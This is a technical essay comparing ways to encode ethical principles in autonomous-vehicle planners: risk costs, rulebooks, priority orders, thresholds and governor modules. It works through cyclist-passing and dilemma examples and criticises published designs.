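A collision could happen at several moments along a trajectory, and these possibilities are not independent, so the planner measures risk as the highest value of probability times harm at any one moment. This is quick to compute, but a car that stays dangerously close to a cyclist for three seconds gets the same risk value as one that is equally close for an instant.

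### The maximum acceptable risk

A trajectory is valid only if its risk is no higher than the *maximum acceptable risk*, R_max. In one illustration, passing two cyclists would exceed this limit, so the car stays behind them, no matter how much time passing would save. If every trajectory exceeds the limit or leads to a collision, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and minimises only the risk costs until a valid trajectory becomes available.

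The limit cannot be zero, because the car would then never move. Geisslinger and colleagues compare it to a speed limit, which also allows some danger in exchange for mobility. They do not propose a value. They suggest starting from the safety of human drivers, but expect the public to demand that automated vehicles be much safer. A 2023 follow-up, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, proposes weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when approving medicines.

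The planner uses the formula 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)… to combine the risks that different collisions pose to the car's own passengers, so risks of 0.001 and 0.002 give a total just under 0.003. It does not combine risks this way for other road users, because it has less information about the dangers they face from elsewhere.

A risk limit for a single manoeuvre can sound safer than it is. If 10,000 cars each pass one cyclist a day, with a 0.0001 risk of serious injury each time, the fleet will seriously injure about one cyclist a day. A regulator approving a value for R_max would need an estimate of how many injuries that value allows across the fleet.

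### Four costs for sharing risk

For valid trajectories, the planner adds the costs of risk, discomfort and lost time. The risk cost has four parts:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The weights w determine how much each part matters.

- *Total risk*, J_B, is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of road users.
- *Equality*, J_E, is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs.
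- *The worst-off*, J_M, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- *Responsibility*, J_R, reduces the importance of risks to people who are responsible for the danger.

One preprint of the paper repeats J_B at the end of the formula instead of J_R. Copying that version would cancel total risk out of the calculation. The preprint that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 has J_R, which matches the explanation in the text of both preprints.

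The following example compares two plans for a situation with three road users:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risks | 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 | 0.001, 0.002, 0.024 |
| Total-risk cost, J_B | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Equality cost, J_E | 0 | 0.0153 |

Plan B has the lower total, but one person bears most of it. The differences between the three pairs are 0.001, 0.023 and 0.022, which average 0.0153. If the other costs are the same, the planner prefers A when

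0.010 w_B < 0.009 w_B + 0.0153 w_E

This is true once w_E exceeds about 0.065 of w_B. Even a small weight on equality can therefore change the decision.

The decision is also sensitive to errors. If the third person's risk under B is 0.027 instead of 0.024, a difference of one eighth, the plans have the same total risk. A model fitted to past crashes is unlikely to be that accurate for a single collision. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that such models lack important information, such as the strength of a particular vehicle. A builder could avoid false precision by treating plans as tied on total risk unless the difference is larger than the likely error, and comparing tied plans on equality.

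The equality cost can also make things worse for one person without helping anyone. Suppose plan C has risks of 0.010, 0.010 and 0.002. It is as good as A for two people and better for the third. But its total-risk cost is 0.0073 and its equality cost is 0.0053, so with equal weights its combined cost is 0.0127, while A's is 0.010. The planner therefore chooses A, which exposes the third person to five times the risk they would face under C. Philosophers call the objection based on such cases the *levelling-down objection* to equality. A builder could prevent this by discarding any plan whenever another is at least as fast and comfortable, no riskier for anyone and safer for somebody.

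The cost for the worst-off is based on the philosopher John Rawls's argument that a just society gives priority to its least advantaged members. Because this cost ignores probability, it can be far larger than the others. In the earlier collision, the cyclist's harm is 0.15 and the risk only 0.0015, so with γ = 1 the worst-off cost is 100 times the cyclist's risk. With γ = 4, the worst-off cost falls to 0.0005. The effects of the three costs can therefore differ greatly even when their weights are equal, depending on γ.

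*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises a published reply to the algorithm, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023). According to this summary, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the algorithm takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose one another. Conflict between principles is to be expected, and the weights are there to settle it. The objection about context is harder to answer, because Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and it is not obvious that the same principle should govern a lane change.

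### Reducing protection for people who cause danger

The responsibility cost is

J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ

where Rᵢ is a person's risk and rᵢ is that person's share of responsibility, from 0 up to but not including 1. Geisslinger and colleagues give three grounds for responsibility. A person may have broken a traffic rule, may be driving a heavy vehicle that endangers others, or may have had more opportunity to avoid the collision, like a driver who runs into the car in front.

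To detect rule-breaking, the planner calculates the area that each road user can physically and lawfully reach. If a collision is physically possible outside that area, the planner can assign responsibility for it to that road user. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will deter people who would step in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. They leave open how much responsibility each violation should carry, and acknowledge that software may be unable to distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger. A child who chases a ball into the road also breaks a rule, and few people would want the car to protect that child less.

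The algorithm divides total risk by the number of road users, but the printed formula for J_R also fails to divide responsibility by that number. With three road users, someone whose responsibility rᵢ is 0.5 adds Rᵢ/3 through the total-risk cost and subtracts Rᵢ/2 through the responsibility cost, which leaves −Rᵢ/6. Apart from the other costs, the planner therefore lowers the total cost by putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say they chose the weights to prevent this. Dividing J_R by the number of road users would fix the problem, because each person would then contribute (1 − rᵢ)Rᵢ/3, which is never negative.

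### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the algorithm in 2,000 scenarios in CommonRoad, a simulator for comparing planners. Some came from recorded traffic, and researchers designed others to be dangerous. The scenarios covered cities, country roads and motorways in regions including the United States, Europe and China.

The study compared three planners. The ethical planner gave equal weights to its risk principles, the selfish planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and the standard planner ignored risk. The ethical planner did not use the responsibility cost, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

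Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Planners that accounted for risk reduced it for everyone. The car's risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to other road users was much lower under the ethical one. Risk fell most for pedestrians and cyclists, and by more than it rose for the car. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the people in the car, because a collision would injure them more severely.

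The results for harm in the simulated crashes were less clear. Other road users as a whole suffered similar harm under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy with the risk estimates to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Crash harm is a more independent test than the risk estimates. The ethical planner had been minimising the same estimates that the researchers used to judge it, so it was likely to do well on them.

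The comparison also does not show which cost produced the benefit, or how the planner would perform with other weights. Builders can investigate both questions with *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, the open code published by the group at the Technical University of Munich (TUMFTM). It has separate weight settings for the three planners. Running one setting on all the scenarios takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor.

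### Who chooses the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example, and think society should agree on the final values. In a later dissertation, Geisslinger obtained weights from a survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, in which each question corresponds to an inequality between costs. For example, preferring plan A to plan B in the table above implies that the equality weight is more than 0.065 times the total-risk weight. Further questions with different risks would narrow the range.

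The answers apply to ordinary driving, unlike votes on trolley cases, but people may find it hard to compare risks as small as 0.002 and 0.024. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) reviews a book in which Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the public has to decide whom to save, whether it wants to or not.

Some differences in weights may be reasonable. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that an automated taxi could give more weight to comfort, and an automated ambulance could keep a wider distance from pedestrians. Goodall is more concerned that manufacturers could secretly favour their own passengers, which might become apparent only from long-term crash statistics. Publishing the weights would help, but an inspector would also have to check the harm model. A manufacturer could leave the weights alone and double the estimated harm to passengers, which would have the same effect on total risk as counting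 each passenger twice.

Gerdes and Thornton warn that enormous differences between weights can cause instability, and this can also affect risk costs. If risk has a weight of 1,000,000 and comfort a weight of 1, a new prediction that changes the estimated risk by 0.00001 changes the total cost by 10, which may be more than the entire cost of discomfort. Geisslinger and colleagues partly avoid the problem by removing trajectories with risk above R_max before they compare costs. A strict priority order would avoid it by replacing the weights.

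### Risk from other people's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Geisslinger algorithm for estimating risk only from the automated car's point of view. Suppose the car passes through another driver's blind spot and then moves in front. The car has measured the gap and planned its next move, so it estimates a low risk. But the other driver did not see it coming and may brake or swerve.

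The algorithm's harm formula gives a cyclist and a car different values for the same collision, so their claim that it ignores differences in both uncertainty and severity is only partly right. But the algorithm does not consider how well other people can predict what the car will do.

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that estimates this uncertainty and can minimise any of three risk costs. The *egoistic* cost covers the risk to the car from its own point of view, and the *altruistic* cost covers the risks to other road users from theirs. The *collective* cost is the average of the two. The planner also has costs for straying from its intended path and speed, so it cannot reduce risk simply by staying still.

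The researchers ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recorded traffic on a US motorway. They set other drivers' uncertainty about the car to low, moderate or high by hand, because the planner had no established model for estimating it. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other costs.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner reduced the risk cost for other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic planner performed worst overall because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective planner did.

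In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic planner turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the collective and altruistic planners waited. Across the T-junction scenarios with moderate uncertainty, the collective planner travelled almost as far on average (51.8 metres) as the egoistic planner (52.3 metres), while the altruistic planner travelled 47.8 metres. In a merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers' uncertainty was low, but slowed down and used a larger gap when uncertainty was moderate or high.

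This behaviour seems considerate as long as the estimate of other drivers' uncertainty is right. If the car wrongly estimates that another driver has seen it, the same cost makes it more likely to take the narrow gap. The simulation could not show what would happen next, because the other vehicles did not react to the car.

The collective cost also weights each unit of risk equally, no matter who bears it. Like the total-risk cost, it would be lower for plan B than for plan A, even though B concentrates most of the risk on one person. A builder could add an equality cost to it.

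Tolksdorf and colleagues also report a numerical fault in their software, which calculates risk at a fixed grid of points. If the estimate of another vehicle's position has very little uncertainty, all of the probability can fall between the points, and the calculated risk is then zero even if the vehicles collide. They prevented this by setting a minimum uncertainty. Builders should test for the same fault with scenes in which a collision is certain, because a crash with zero calculated risk adds no penalty to the planned path.

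### Ethical valence theory

Evans and colleagues compare individual claims instead of adding up risks. In their *ethical valence theory*, everyone on the road has a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger if the likely injury is worse. Everyone also has a *valence*, a rank that reflects how much importance society gives to protecting that kind of person. A *moral profile* specifies how the car should balance the claims and valences of its passengers against those of people outside it.

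The theory applies only in dilemmas, when every available action would endanger somebody or break a traffic law. At other times an ordinary planner drives the car. Evans and colleagues describe two profiles:

- *Risk-averse altruism* protects the person with the highest valence unless this would put the car's passengers at severe risk.
- *Threshold egoism* protects the passengers unless this would put someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

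A risk counts as severe if the change in speed exceeds a threshold taken from injury research. The threshold is 6.94 m/s (25 km/h) for a collision with a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s (28 km/h) for hitting a wall or for a frontal collision between vehicles.

In their hypothetical example, the car must hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the car's own passengers have the lowest. The chosen action depends on the speed:

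| Car's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At 54 km/h, hitting the wall would severely injure the passengers, so the altruistic profile stops protecting the pedestrian and minimises harm to the passengers. The calculation allows for imperfect steering. The car carries out its chosen action with a probability of 0.8 and has a 0.1 chance of each neighbouring result. Aiming at the pedestrian therefore gives the passengers an expected harm of

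0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80 = 2.46

where 8.77 is their harm from hitting the other car and 15.80 their harm from hitting the wall. Aiming at the other car gives 7.02, and aiming at the wall gives 12.64.

The profile names are misleading at this speed, because the altruistic car hits a child to protect its passengers and the egoistic car hits a wall to protect the child. Each car's choice reverses somewhere between the two speeds. Someone who chose a profile by its name could get the opposite of what they wanted in the most dangerous crashes, so a builder should show people the results at several speeds before asking them to choose.

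Comparing claims individually prevents many small benefits from outweighing a terrible injury to one person. But the number of people still has some influence. In the example, when two groups compete, the group with more high-ranking members gets the higher valence.

The valences in the example also depend partly on age, which German and EU rules do not allow a car to use in this way. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest ranking people by vulnerability or type of road user, such as pedestrian or cyclist. That would solve the problem with age, but both profiles can still put passengers ahead of people outside the car, which the EU's approval rules also prohibit. A European builder would need a new profile, perhaps one that protects whoever faces the greatest expected harm, inside or outside the car.

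## Choosing between rules and costs, or combining them

Two builders can agree on their principles, encode them differently and end up with cars that behave differently. Suppose both want a car to leave cyclists the required gap, stay on its own side of a solid line and avoid delay. The car is behind a cyclist, nothing is coming the other way, and the planner offers three options. Following the cyclist costs 17 seconds. A close pass stays in the lane but leaves the cyclist 0.7 metres less than the required gap. A wide pass leaves plenty of room but crosses the line by 1.5 metres. With these invented numbers, the choice depends on the encoding:

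| Encoding | Following | Close pass | Wide pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules on gap and line | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Following |
| Weights: delay 1, line 10, gap 20 | 17 | 14 | 15 | Close pass |
| Weights: delay 1, line 10, gap 40 | 17 | 28 | 15 | Wide pass |
| Weights: delay 1, line 12, gap 40 | 17 | 28 | 18 | Following |
| Priority order: gap, line, delay | (0, 0, 17) | (0.7, 0, 0) | (0, 1.5, 0) | Following |
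| Same order, with an exception for a clear oncoming lane | (0, 0, 17) | (0.7, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | Wide pass |

The weights are costs per second of delay, per metre over the line and per metre of missing gap to the cyclist. With the first set, the car squeezes past the cyclist to save 17 seconds, even though a metre of missing gap counts for twice as much as a metre over the line.

Doubling the gap weight gives the wide pass the lowest cost, and raising the line weight from 10 to 12 then makes following the lowest-cost option again. But the final weights fix only this encounter. If the close pass were 0.4 metres short instead of 0.7, its cost would be 16, again the lowest. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* describes weights as highly dependent on the scenario, which makes them laborious to tune.

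Under the priority order, the car compares the options on the gap first, on the line only if they tie, and on delay last. As with ETHAN's ranked principles, it then follows no matter how long the delay. The last set of weights handles this better, because the car follows if the expected delay is less than 18 seconds and makes the wide pass if it is longer.

Some of the danger arises because the planner considers so few options. If the close pass already runs along the line, shifting it 0.7 metres further from the cyclist would leave the full gap. Under the first weights, that pass would cost only 7, less than any of the three existing options. A builder should check which options the planner generates before adjusting the weights.

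A weighted sum can fail to select a sensible compromise even when one is among the options. Suppose the car could wait 8 seconds for the road to widen and then pass, crossing the line by 0.9 metres. With delay weighted at 1 per second, this option beats following only if the line weight is below 10, and beats the wide pass only if it is above 13.3, so no line weight selects it. A rule that requires the full gap and limits crossing to one metre, combined with a cost for delay, does select it.

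### Information, explanation and proof

To apply a rule, the module only has to determine whether an option breaks it, but to calculate a cost it must also estimate by how much. In the first weighted sum, an error of 0.1 metres in measuring the gap changes the total by 2, which is enough to reverse the choice between the two passes. The gap rule forbids the close pass with or without this error. Errors do matter near a rule's limit, however. If the gap is within a few centimetres of the requirement, the same error can turn a forbidden pass into a permitted one.

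Decisions based on rules are easier to explain than decisions based on costs. A car using the priority order can report that the wide pass crossed a solid line and following did not, which is a reason a regulator can dispute. If the car used the last set of weights instead, it could report only that a cost of 17 is less than a cost of 18, or list the three weights, each of which the regulator could dispute.

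Dennis and Fisher argue that optimising several objectives at once makes a system harder to understand and verify. They describe robots that scored each possible action by how close it would bring people and the robot to danger, and how close it would bring the robot to its goal. The robots then combined these scores in a weighted sum. Before researchers could verify the program, they had to convert the sum into logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot would suffer it.

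Costs have the advantage when principles conflict, because some option always has the lowest total. Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*, objects that hard-wired rules leave a machine with no course of action when every option does some harm. Narayanan proposes fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the cyclist is in danger" can be partly true. This removes sharp cut-offs, but somebody still has to decide how true the statement is at a gap of 1.2 metres, which is much like choosing a cost. Narayanan's objection applies to rules without exceptions or priorities, and most engineers respond to it by combining rules and costs.

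### Soft constraints

Soft constraints, which Gerdes and Thornton use for unavoidable collisions, can also cover the cyclist's gap. The planner would minimise

J + ρs², subject to required gap − actual gap ≤ s and s ≥ 0

Here J covers ordinary costs such as delay, and the *slack* s is the shortfall in metres that the planner permits. The penalty ρ determines how much that shortfall adds to the total cost.

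Squaring the slack makes the penalty for small violations very small. With ρ = 40, the penalty is 19.6 for a shortfall of 0.7 metres but only 0.4 for one of 0.1 metres, so the car would pass ten centimetres too close to the cyclist to save half a second. A penalty proportional to s behaves more like a rule, because above a certain weight the planner breaks the constraint only when no option satisfies it.

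In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) chose the squared form anyway because it made their calculations more reliable. Their controller, developed at the self-driving truck company TORC Robotics, sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The penalty weights fall from 100 million in the top tier to 1 in the bottom one. Limits on steering, acceleration and speed are hard constraints, but collision avoidance is a soft one. Hajieghrary and colleagues state that a large enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one.

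In simulations of 150 recorded Waymo scenarios, the controller's average compliance with sixteen safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human drivers'. It did worse than the drivers on some rules, including speed limits (2.3 points lower) and staying on the drivable surface (2.1 points lower). The controller relaxed its collision constraint on about 2.5 per cent of steps, which means that it allowed less than the set safety distance, not necessarily that it crashed.

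The controller recalculates its plan ten times a second and logs how far it relaxed each rule, so that engineers can review its choices afterwards. It usually found a plan in 28 milliseconds, but without a time limit the slowest calculation took 5.74 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 80 metres. Limiting the solving time cut the maximum to 104 milliseconds, but meant that the controller sometimes used an unfinished solution.

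Following distance is in the bottom tier, below comfort, although the tier names do not reveal this. Its formula is crude and reacts to vehicles in any direction, but its low weight stops this from disturbing the driving. A regulator who approved "safety before comfort" would probably not expect the car to put a smooth ride ahead of its distance from the vehicle in front.

### Strict priority orders

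Mathematicians call a strict priority order *lexicographic* because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only if the first letters match. Planners usually apply such an order in stages. The planner finds the smallest achievable violation of the top rule, keeps only the trajectories that achieve it, and searches those for the smallest violation of the next rule. Each stage is a separate optimisation, so planning with a long list of rules takes a long time. *Minimum-violation planning* is the general name for methods that look for the least bad trajectory when none satisfies every rule.

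Under strict priority, a tiny difference on a higher rule can outweigh a large difference on a lower one. In an example from *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, a trajectory with violations of (3.005, 100) ranks above one with (3.006, 2), although the difference on the top rule is negligible. Likewise, a car with the gap rule at the top would reject a pass that left the cyclist a gap one millimetre too small, however long the alternative took.

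The paper's remedy is to sort violations into levels, so that exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h counts the same but exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as worse. This also allows the planner to work with a single number. In the paper's example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Collision has levels 0 and 1, lack of progress has levels 0 to 6, and leaving the lane has levels 0 to 3. The score is

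S = 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + leaving the lane

The last two terms add up to at most 27, so no amount of delay or lane crossing can outweigh a collision. A trajectory that goes around the vehicle and returns to its lane scores 5. One that stays in its lane but makes little progress scores 20, and one that hits the vehicle scores 48. The weighted sum preserves the strict priority order because each term has a maximum. The weights in the cyclist example did not guarantee this, because nothing limited how much a delay could add to the total.

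However, if two trajectories fall into the same level on the top rule, the planner uses a lower rule to choose between them, and may pick the one that ranks lower in the exact order. In tests on 10,000 randomly generated problems with a very simple model of motion, more levels brought the results closer to those of the exact order. But more levels also make the planner sensitive to small differences again, so the builder has to decide which differences matter.

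### Rulebooks

A priority order must rank every pair of rules, including pairs nobody has discussed. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) removed this requirement in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and said its cars used the method.

In a *rulebook*, each rule is a function that gives an outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. A violation makes an outcome worse but never infeasible. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still brakes when it cannot avoid a crash.

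The rulebook then ranks the rules, but it can leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) describes this as compensation, in which a better result on a higher-ranked rule makes up for a worse result on a lower one. If neither outcome is at least as good as the other, the rulebook does not determine which to choose.

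Suppose a regulator ranks leaving the cyclist enough room above both not crossing the line and avoiding delay, but does not rank those two against each other. Following the cyclist and passing wide both beat passing close, because they leave the cyclist more room. Following does better than passing wide on the line but worse on delay, and no higher rule separates them. The rulebook therefore excludes the dangerous close pass but does not choose between following and passing wide, a choice on which reasonable people disagree.

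The car still has to act, so developers add detail until the order is complete. Censi and colleagues allow three kinds of change: ranking a pair of rules that was unranked, merging rules of equal rank into one score, and adding a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these changes reverses an earlier preference, so the close pass stays excluded whichever ones a manufacturer makes. The manufacturer could rank the line rule above the delay rule, which gives following, or the delay rule above the line rule, which gives the wide pass. It could also rank the two equally and add their weighted scores. If delay is weighted at 1 per second, the choice switches from the wide pass to following when the line weight passes 11.3 per metre.

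Censi and colleagues tried different rulebooks in the planner of a Renault Zoe research car. In one experiment, they gave the planner false input showing two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead and were moving towards the car, one of them on the wrong side of the road. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because that path left more braking distance. When the rulebook treated a collision that was the car's own fault as worse than one caused by somebody else, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side.

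The second rulebook produced the harder impact, since the planner had swerved to reduce the speed of impact. Ranking fault first protects the manufacturer in court and may also protect a driver who did nothing wrong, but a builder should not describe it simply as a safety rule.

Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production code contained about 15 rules, and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They thought public debate and regulation should settle the priorities for safety and liability, leaving the remaining details to manufacturers.

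### How well rulebooks match people's judgements

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote a larger rulebook of 19 rules and arranged most of them in groups, with critical safety rules at the top and rules about the road next. They compared it with an existing dataset of people's preferences between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. The rulebook agreed with the majority about 81 per cent of the time. A typical individual in the dataset did so about 84 per cent of the time, so there was little room to do better with a single ranking.

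Choosing a separate order for each scenario raised agreement to about 86 per cent. In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. The standard order favoured swerving to give them more room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. People may therefore want the ranking to depend on the circumstances, but the separate orders were fitted to known scenarios, so how well they would work in new ones is unclear.

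Small changes in wording also affected the results. The original rule about staying on the correct side of the road applied to the whole car. When Chang and colleagues applied it only to the car's centre, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell to 79 per cent. Under this weaker rule, a car passing a cyclist could have almost half its width over the line without a violation. A manufacturer could change a car's behaviour by redefining a rule, without changing the regulator's ranking, so the regulator has to approve the definitions as well.

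### Thresholds and the trade-offs inside them

In practice, rulebooks and priority orders still trade one principle against another through their thresholds. For example, the builder of the order that put the cyclist's gap first might ignore shortfalls of less than 0.75 metres to allow for measurement error. All three options then tie on the gap, the wide pass loses because it crosses the line, and the close pass beats following because it causes less delay. The car therefore makes the close pass that the ranking was meant to prevent, even though the ranking has not changed.

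*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) shows the same effect with uncertain outcomes. Each rule gets a measure of risk, such as the average or worst possible violation, and a threshold below which all risks count as equally acceptable. Without thresholds, the car would keep reducing the risk on its top rule, and the lower rules would hardly ever matter.

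In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The top rule is to avoid hitting them, followed by staying in the lane. Traffic flow and comfort come below that and are unranked against each other. Slowing down makes people more likely to step out, because they think the car is giving way:

| Action | Chance that someone steps out | Speed on reaching them |
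|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s |
| Slow gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s |
| Brake hard | 2% | Stops in time |
| Keep going, but move over by 1 metre | 0.1% | Misses them |

The builder's choice of thresholds can lead to any of the four actions. If the builder accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, the car keeps going. If the builder accepts only a lower chance, the car brakes hard, or moves over if the lane rule tolerates a deviation of one metre. If the builder instead sets a limit of between 13.2 and 15 m/s on the worst possible impact speed, the car slows gently. This result is alarming because gentle braking has the highest average collision score of the four. It reduces the impact speed slightly but makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping going does.

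Setting a threshold of 0.1 per cent, like setting a weight, means deciding how much danger to pedestrians to accept for the sake of traffic flow and comfort. But thresholds have practical advantages. People can discuss a collision probability or a shortfall in the gap, measured in metres, more easily than an exchange rate between metres and seconds. Builders can also set the levels for one rule without recalculating the weights of all the others, although, as the 0.75-metre example shows, they still have to check the effect on the final choice.

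Thresholds also make some guarantees possible. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes an algorithm that divides the possible plans into regions and discards those that cannot contain the best one. If time runs out, it returns the best plan found so far, with a proven limit for each rule on how much excess risk could still be avoided by choosing another plan under consideration. The proof requires a known bound on how quickly each risk can change as the plan changes. Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on a simulated motorway merge. The guarantee applies to the search and does not show that the thresholds are well chosen.

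### Matching the encoding to the decision

A hard constraint suits anything the planner can always satisfy. Examples are physical limits and the ban on comparing people by age or sex, which the software can always satisfy by leaving that information out. A rule against collisions is sometimes impossible to satisfy, so it belongs at the top of a priority order instead, with a measure of severity.

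Costs suit comfort and travel time, where a small gain in one can reasonably balance a small loss in the other. They also suit dividing risk between road users, as in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, provided that a limit removes unacceptable trajectories first. A strict ranking of people would work badly here, because the car could impose a large risk on one person to spare another a tiny one.

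Researchers disagree about how to encode traffic law. Gerdes and Thornton prefer to treat it as a cost, and compare this to the way drivers weigh a faster journey against the chance and price of a speeding ticket. They also note that Google programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit when this was safer. Censi and colleagues instead rank traffic rules below safety, which allows a car to cross a double line to avoid a collision but not to save a few seconds. Ranking seems better for deciding whether to cross a solid line to pass a cyclist. A cost allows the car to cross whenever the expected delay is long enough, without anyone having to specify how long that is. With ranked rules, designers can write an exception for when the oncoming lane is clear, and an approval authority can examine it before the car uses it.

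For the car behind the cyclist, a builder could therefore rank the rule on the passing gap first, with a tolerance no larger than the sensors' measurement error. The rule against crossing the line would come second, with an exception when the oncoming lane is clear and the expected delay reaches a set minimum. The builder can treat comfort and the remaining delay as costs. The car in the opening example makes the wide pass if the minimum is 15 seconds but stays behind the cyclist if it is 20. The regulator has only this minimum to approve and can see how changing it affects the decision.

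## Placing the module beside the driving software

A builder who has settled on a passing gap, a rule about solid lines and a minimum delay still has to decide which component applies them and how much power it has over the planner. The positions below run roughly from the most authority to the least:

| Position | What the planner gets | If the module fails or is late |
|---|---|---|
| Term inside the planner | A cost or limit for every trajectory | The planner has no plan either |
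| Governor | Permission or a veto | The planner must treat silence as one or the other |
| Arbiter | A ranking of its options | The planner uses its own ranking |
| Module that proposes options | A ranking and some new options | The car also loses the new options |
| Adviser | A recommendation it can refuse | The car drives as if it had no module |

Researchers have tried most of these designs on small laboratory robots or in simulation. Builders therefore have to study how the parts are connected to predict how a car would cope if the ethics module responded late.

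### Principles inside the planner

*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) cites several designs that build an ethical theory into the planning, so that the software prefers actions that protect people. The risk costs in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner are also built into the planning. A principle built in this way can affect every trajectory the planner considers, including those it would discard before sending any to a separate module.

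This gives the principles a lot of influence but makes them hard to isolate. If an error in the ethical term gives every trajectory an infinite penalty, the planner can't rank them. If the term takes too long to calculate, the whole plan is late. To handle either fault, the car needs a simpler backup planner that can at least slow it down in its lane.

### Governors

A governor leaves the planning alone and checks the result. Arkin's ethical governor for military robots works in four steps, as Dennis and Fisher describe it:

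1. It intercepts an action that the robot's control software has proposed.
2. It gathers evidence about the situation and expresses it as logical statements.
3. It checks the action against lists of prohibitions and obligations.
4. It blocks the action if it breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet, and otherwise passes it on.

For a car, the action might be a trajectory that passes the cyclist, and the evidence might be that the line is solid and a van is 200 metres away. When Arkin's governor blocks an action, it also reports which constraint the action would violate, so that the planning software can look for an alternative.

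A military robot can carry on without an action its governor has blocked, but a moving car always needs a trajectory. If the governor vetoes passing a cyclist while the car is still behind, the car can safely keep following. If it vetoes completing the pass once the car is alongside the cyclist, the car could be left in the oncoming lane. To prevent this, the planner could submit every pass with a plan for abandoning it, and the governor could check both before the car pulls out.

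The builder also has to decide what the driving software should do when the module doesn't answer. If the software has proposed passing another vehicle, it can treat the lack of an answer as a veto, because the car loses only time. Emergency braking should go ahead without waiting for an answer.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out that governors evaluate single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of deviations from acceptable behaviour. This would help the cyclist. Each five seconds of following is acceptable on its own, so a governor could approve it 120 times in ten minutes without tracking how long the car has been close behind the cyclist.

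In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin adapted the design for a robot that monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. The disease can stop patients from showing their feelings in their faces, so carers may misread them. Vetoing the robot's own actions would not help with this, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with six if-then rules that make the robot intervene, for example when a patient shouts, falls silent or leaves the room.

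A pressure sensor in the seat detects when the patient gets up, but the robot intervenes only if the absence lasts for a set time, because the patient may just have shifted position. A car's module needs similar delays so that one bad sensor reading doesn't cause a veto, but each delay slows the module's response to a real problem.

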